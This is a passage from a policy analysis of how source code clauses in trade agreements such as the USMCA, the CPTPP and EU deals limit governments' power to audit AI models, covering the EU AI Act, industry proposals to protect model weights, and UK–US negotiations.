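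The best evidence that a source code clause has affected an AI law comes from internal European Commission documents, which Irion obtained through a freedom of information request. Euractiv's *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* (2023) reported what they contained. *Digital Trade Rulez*, an issue of the trade policy newsletter Most Favoured Nation, quotes the Euractiv report at length.

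In a note dated 9 April 2021, the Commission's trade department asked for changes to the draft AI Act. Euractiv reported that the aim was to bring the draft into line with the EU–UK agreement. The draft gave "full" access to source code to market surveillance authorities, which check products on the market, and to notified bodies, which are authorised to assess whether products meet EU requirements. The trade department wanted to remove "full", specify that notified bodies would see the code only to assess whether a high-risk system met the Act's requirements, and impose confidentiality duties on both groups. The Commission made all these changes before it published its proposal later that month.

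So a clause can affect a law without any dispute, but the changes here were modest. Both groups kept access to source code, and a careful drafter might have added a purpose limit and confidentiality duties anyway. Jones and colleagues wrote that the EU had to scale back its regulatory ambitions, which is a strong description of these edits.

The final Act restricts access to code further. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, a market surveillance authority must give reasons for its request and need the code to assess conformity. It must also have exhausted testing and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. The trade department's reported requests did not include this last condition, which may have been added for reasons unrelated to trade. It would still help the EU in a dispute, because the authority would already have tried the less restrictive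 alternatives that a complaining state would suggest.

The EU gave itself broader powers over general-purpose models. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, and the Commission can request access to the model's source code without first exhausting other methods. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. Because these experts act for a public authority, they fit the exceptions for regulators better than an auditor hired by the developer.

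These powers are only starting to take effect. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement for new general-purpose models, and August 2027 for those on the market before August 2025. The detailed rules for evaluations entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

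Regulators will have little use for Article 74's power to demand source code until the requirements it helps them check take effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies those requirements from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation also gives the AI Office the same power over some systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and lets the office appoint outside auditors.

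### Industry's reply

CCIA told the US government in November 2025 that there was "no credible evidence" that the USMCA's digital rules would constrain reasonable American laws, enacted or proposed. It added that other countries had since adopted many of the same rules in agreements among themselves, which it saw as a sign of growing consensus that the rules are useful and adaptable.

The two best-known American state laws on advanced AI don't require developers to hand over source code. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes a similar approach. No government is known to have brought a formal dispute under a source code clause. Public Citizen notes that the United States relied on other chapters of the USMCA when it challenged Canada's digital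 services tax.

But American law is a poor test of how much the clause restricts governments. Under the USMCA, the United States must protect only Canadian and Mexican owners of software, and most of the developers that these state laws target are American. The clause restricts Canada and Mexico much more, because they must protect American developers. CCIA's claim does not cover Canadian or Mexican law.

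Legislators have also proposed stricter requirements than those in SB 53. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor the unredacted materials it needed. In Canada, the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order a company suspected of breaking the law to hire an independent auditor. That bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, before anyone could test whether such an order could include source code without breaching the USMCA.

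Some critics suspect that the clauses also deter governments from proposing audit laws at all. This is hard to check because officials who drop an idea rarely publish their reasons. The Commission's note became public only because Irion asked for it, and it shows that officials narrowed a power but kept it.

The EU's later decision to give itself wide access to general-purpose models also doesn't disprove that the clauses deter governments from requiring audits. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the EU's clauses with Japan and the UK do not protect code that those companies hold at home. The legal advice that officials in Canada, Mexico or Japan gave on their own draft AI laws would be better evidence, since all three countries have promised to protect American developers' source code.

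## From US withdrawal to the dispute over model weights, 2023 to 2026

The United States backed source code clauses in the TPP and the USMCA, but in October 2023 it dropped its proposal for one at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Within about two years it was again asking other countries to accept such clauses. New Zealand, an original member of the CPTPP, had begun to doubt them before the United States did.

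### New Zealand and the United States change course

In New Zealand the objections came from Māori. The Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission that investigates claims that the Crown has broken its 1840 treaty with Māori, released its report on the CPTPP in November 2021 and published the final version in 2023. It found that the Crown had breached its duty to actively protect Māori interests because the Crown relied on the agreement's exceptions to deal with the risks of the electronic commerce chapter. According to Jones and colleagues, the tribunal found that the CPTPP's source code clause did not adequately address Māori concerns about biased assumptions in training data and algorithm design.

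The government does not have to follow such findings. New Zealand's 2022 agreement with Britain has no source code clause, but the agreement it signed with the EU in July 2023 has one. Jones and colleagues therefore overstate the change when they report that New Zealand stopped negotiating these clauses after the findings. They themselves cite the EU clause, Article 12.11, as an example of better drafting on public procurement. New Zealand also still has to observe the CPTPP.

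On 25 October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for rules it had proposed on source code, cross-border data flows and the location of servers in electronic commerce negotiations among about 90 WTO members. According to the law firm Wiley's *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023), American officials said they wanted to "provide enough policy space" for debate on these subjects. Earlier that month, they had paused similar proposals in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a separate set of talks with Asian and Pacific countries.

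Senator Ron Wyden, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Finance Committee, called the decision a "win for China" and said it abandoned democratic allies. The US Chamber of Commerce, the Coalition of Services Industries and the National Foreign Trade Council complained that the United States was giving up its leading role in writing digital trade rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren, also a Democrat, had criticised the old policy as too friendly to big business.

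Wyden had a point about source code in particular, because China was taking part in the WTO talks and a clause there could have bound it directly, though only if China chose to accept it. The withdrawal left the clauses in the USMCA and the US–Japan agreement in force, so Canada, Mexico and Japan gained no new freedom to inspect American software.

In July 2024 Australia, Japan and Singapore, which led the WTO talks, published a text that covers topics such as electronic signatures and spam but has no source code clause. The United States did not endorse it. Adding the agreement to the WTO's rulebook requires the consent of every member, and India has objected. Even if its supporters apply it among themselves, it will not limit their ability to demand source code from software companies. Source code clauses have continued to spread through smaller agreements. Jones and colleagues list the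 EU, the UK, Australia, Singapore and Japan among the governments that kept negotiating them after the American withdrawal.

### The return of American support

Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025. The next month, his administration warned that it would investigate foreign digital taxes and regulations it considered discriminatory, and would respond with tariffs (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). It then negotiated a series of Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, in which other countries make trade commitments and the United States limits the tariffs it charges them.

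The technology association CCIA told a British parliamentary committee in *UK trade with the US* (2026) that the source code clauses in these agreements prohibit mandatory transfers of "source code, algorithms, or other proprietary technologies" as a condition of market access. AFTINET, an Australian campaign network critical of the clauses, says in *the UK-US Digital Trade Agreement puts Big Tech regulation at risk*, its summary of a British report, that all recent American trade agreements include rules protecting source code and algorithms.

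If CCIA's description follows the treaty wording closely, these clauses differ from the USMCA's in two ways that matter for AI audits. First, they may already protect model weights, which are probably not source code but are plausibly a "proprietary technology". Second, CCIA mentions only transfers, whereas the CPTPP and the USMCA forbid governments from requiring either transfer or access. An auditor who examined a model on the developer's own computers and took nothing away might not need a transfer.

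CCIA did not describe the exceptions. These could matter more than the ban, because a regulator not covered by an exception would have to rely on whatever general defences the agreement provides.

The new agreements also extend protection to American developers in countries where they may have had none. Some of the commitments bind only the other country. CCIA quotes one in which Cambodia promises not to introduce digital competition rules that "unreasonably or unjustifiably" restrict American commerce. If the source code clauses are also one-sided, they don't restrict Congress or the American states, which would answer the complaint that such clauses constrain American lawmakers. They would still restrict a foreign regulator that wants to audit an American model.

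American pressure may also lead governments to change their laws without a treaty clause requiring it. In *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?*, Giardini (2025) found that this pressure affected governments' domestic policies as well as their international commitments, and called the formal deals "only the visible tip of the iceberg". If a government drops an audit requirement to avoid a tariff, better exceptions in a source code clause would not protect that requirement.

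### The proposal to protect model weights

The USMCA requires its members to review the agreement after six years, and the American government asked for comments in advance. CCIA's *Comments Regarding the Operation of USMCA* (2025) contains the main industry proposal on AI. CCIA wanted to keep the digital trade chapter unchanged because it feared that renegotiating the chapter would weaken it. It proposed a separate annex on AI, in which the three countries would promise not to mandate "disclosure of AI model weights as a condition for marketing an AI application".

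Developers have good reason to guard weights even more closely than code. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can often remove its safeguards with further training. Every regulator or auditor that holds a copy is another target for thieves. The risk of theft is a strong argument against making developers send their weights to a government office, but a weaker one against inspection on the developer's premises.

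The proposal leaves open whether "disclosure" includes that kind of inspection. If it means only handing over a copy, Canada could still require developers to let auditors study a model's activations under supervision. If it includes any viewing of the model's internals, Canada could no longer make a white-box audit a condition of sale. Adding one sentence to the annex could settle the question.

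CCIA did not propose an exception for regulators either. The exception in Article 19.16 applies to source code and algorithms, so it would not cover weights unless the annex repeated it. Without it, a Canadian inspector might be able to demand a model's code before release but not its weights, even though the weights reveal more about what the model has learned. Because the promise concerns conditions for marketing, a regulator should still be able to demand weights in an investigation after release.

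Three other parts of the annex could affect audit laws:

- **Thresholds.** Governments would avoid "arbitrary numerical thresholds of user base or compute power" that disadvantage specific suppliers. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both use the amount of computation spent on training to identify the models that need most scrutiny. A Canadian audit law that did the same would invite an argument about whether its number was arbitrary.
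- **Mutual recognition.** If Canada required a conformity assessment for an AI system, it would have to accept the results of one carried out in the United States. Depending on the drafting, Canada might have to accept a black-box test where its own law required more.
- **Existing chapters.** The three countries would confirm that the core rules of the digital trade chapter apply to AI systems. This would make it harder to argue that Article 19.16 was written for ordinary software and does not extend to AI.

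### The case for deletion

The day after CCIA filed its comments, seventeen Members of Congress (2025), led by Representative Pramila Jayapal, asked the US Trade Representative to remove Article 19.16. They repeated the critics' objections that external AI audits generally require source code and that the article's exception is too narrow. They also thought the article redundant, because WTO rules already require governments to protect confidential information that companies, such as drug companies, submit for regulatory approval.

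New York City's law on hiring tools shows that not every external audit needs source code. The claim about redundancy also needs qualifying, because the WTO rule on data submitted for approval covers medicines and agricultural chemicals and limits what a government may do with information it has received, while Article 19.16 limits what the government may ask for. If the aim is to stop officials from passing secrets to a competitor, a confidentiality duty addresses that directly and still allows the audit. It is no substitute, however, if the aim is to keep officials from seeing the code at all, perhaps because the company does not trust them to keep it safe.

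By contrast, the members proposed rewriting the USMCA's rule on data transfers to include a broad exception for public policy. A panel would presume that a government's measure qualified unless the complaining state showed otherwise. The members did not suggest the same exception for source code, but it would be a plausible compromise. It would keep the rule against forced disclosure while no longer requiring regulators to prove that they needed the code. Its effect would depend largely on how easily another government could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that officials had demanded code only from foreign companies.

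Senator Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky repeated the request for deletion on 22 July 2026. They also objected to protecting weights, which they understood as a ban on asking for information about how weights operate. Under CCIA's narrower wording, a government could still require a developer to explain its model or submit it for testing, but could not make disclosure of the weights themselves a condition of marketing.

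### Two ways to redraft the clause

Jones and colleagues wrote their 2024 brief for the British government, but their two options would work equally well in the USMCA. Their preferred option is to drop source code clauses and strengthen the articles on trade secrets already in many trade agreements. The strengthened articles would forbid people to obtain, disclose or use source code in ways "contrary to honest commercial practices", a standard taken from an existing intellectual property treaty, and would explicitly exempt regulation of AI risks.

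Under this option, a software company could sue over a stolen trade secret in a domestic court, whereas it cannot enforce a source code clause itself. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the company would then depend on the courts of the country where the theft took place. That is a weak remedy if that country's government took the code, the case that source code clauses were meant to address.

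Their second option is to keep the clause but rewrite it. The new text would define source code narrowly, excluding application programming interfaces. It would also define permitted audits by their function, so the exception covered any assessment "by or on behalf of" a regulator or court. A private auditor working for a regulator would then not have to prove it was a "designated conformity assessment body". Workers, consumers and researchers could also receive information where a law entitled them to it.

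Jones and colleagues suggest a broad exemption, modelled on the EU's treatment of privacy, so that the exceptions would not need rewriting every few years. The EU–New Zealand agreement lets each side adopt the measures "it deems appropriate" to protect personal data. Similar wording for AI would largely free governments from having to prove that their measures are necessary. It would also make the clause easy to evade, because a government that wanted a foreign company's code for its own industry could call the demand AI regulation. Requiring governments to treat domestic and foreign developers alike, and to keep the code confidential, would remove much of that danger.

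The table applies these proposals to the hypothetical Canadian law described earlier, which would require an American developer to give its code and weights to an independent auditor before releasing a model. The table does not account for the general and security exceptions.

| Version of the USMCA | Code | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current text | Probably a breach, unless the auditor acts for a regulator | Probably allowed |
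| CCIA's annex added | As under the current text | Breach |
| Article 19.16 deleted, as Members of Congress asked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deletion with stronger trade secret rules, from Jones and colleagues | Allowed, with confidentiality | Allowed, with confidentiality |
| Redraft with a broad exemption, from Jones and colleagues | Allowed if the law addresses risks from AI | Allowed |

Deleting the clause would affect Canada and Mexico most, though the CPTPP's own source code clause would still bind them. Changing the CPTPP clause requires the consent of every member.

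### The USMCA under annual review

The United States declined to renew the USMCA on 1 July 2026 (Heerman, 2026, *USMCA fails to renew—but it’s not over yet*). The agreement still runs until 2036 (Mendoza, 2026, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*), so Article 19.16 continues to bind all three countries. Any of them can leave the agreement on six months' notice, but none can remove an individual article without the others' consent.

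The three governments must now meet for a review every year until they agree to an extension. In October the US Trade Representative's office invited comments on the agreement's implementation, its effects and whether members are complying. Comments are due by 12 January 2027 (Neuffer 2026, *USTR initiates next stage of USMCA review*). The office also plans a public hearing but had not set a date when it opened the comment period.

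At each annual review, CCIA and its opponents can press their proposals again, and the United States can again ask for concessions. Mendoza reports that the United States now charges a 50 per cent tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods. Canada has already abandoned its digital services tax. If the American government adopted CCIA's proposal on weights, Canada might accept it in return for lower tariffs, especially since Canada has no general AI audit law to repeal.

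### Talks between Britain and the United States

Britain has no source code clause with the United States, so it could require American developers that keep their code in the United States to open it to auditors without breaching such a clause. This freedom matters if, as Jones and colleagues thought, Britain's experience with voluntary access to AI models shows the need for compulsory disclosure. A new trade agreement could remove the freedom before Parliament uses it.

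The two governments agreed the general terms of an Economic Prosperity Deal in May 2025. That September they announced a Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on cooperation in AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. In its July 2026 evidence, CCIA urged them to add a digital trade agreement with binding rules, including protection for source code and algorithms. It said the rules would still allow "appropriate regulatory testing and oversight", and cited a broad consensus that testing does not require source code.

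The EU does not share that consensus, and its 2026 regulation on evaluating general-purpose models allows officials to request source code. CCIA has a stronger argument when it says that most consumers would learn little about an automated decision from reading code, but a regulator may have to check whether the company's explanation is true.

The Trade Justice Movement, a British coalition of campaign groups, attacked the idea of such an agreement in *The Price of the Deal* in October 2026. According to AFTINET's summary of the report, American-style source code rules would make it significantly harder for Britain to require safety tests, independent audits or information about how AI systems work. They could also hamper Ofcom, the communications regulator, which relies on information about platforms' algorithms to enforce the Online Safety Act.

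The warning is most convincing for independent audits that involve source code, and least convincing for safety tests that need only a model's outputs. Ofcom could use an exception like the USMCA's in a specific investigation, but its routine requests for information about algorithms would be more vulnerable. British negotiators could protect far more kinds of audit by insisting on the wording of the UK's agreement with Ukraine than by accepting the American text.

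The UK's Department for Business and Trade told Parliament in May 2026 that the continuing talks covered digital issues and technology. It promised that British trade deals would "always respect the regulatory autonomy" of both sides. The promise predates the Trade Justice Movement's report and does not mention source code, so it barely indicates which exceptions ministers would insist on.

By late October, talks on the technology deal had only partly resumed. Kirkwood describes them as stalled over online safety rules and Britain's 2 per cent digital services tax, which the United States wants removed. Andy Burnham's government had said it was willing to discuss the tax. Ministers might find a source code clause easier to concede, because it would cost the Treasury nothing and Britain has already accepted similar clauses with other countries.
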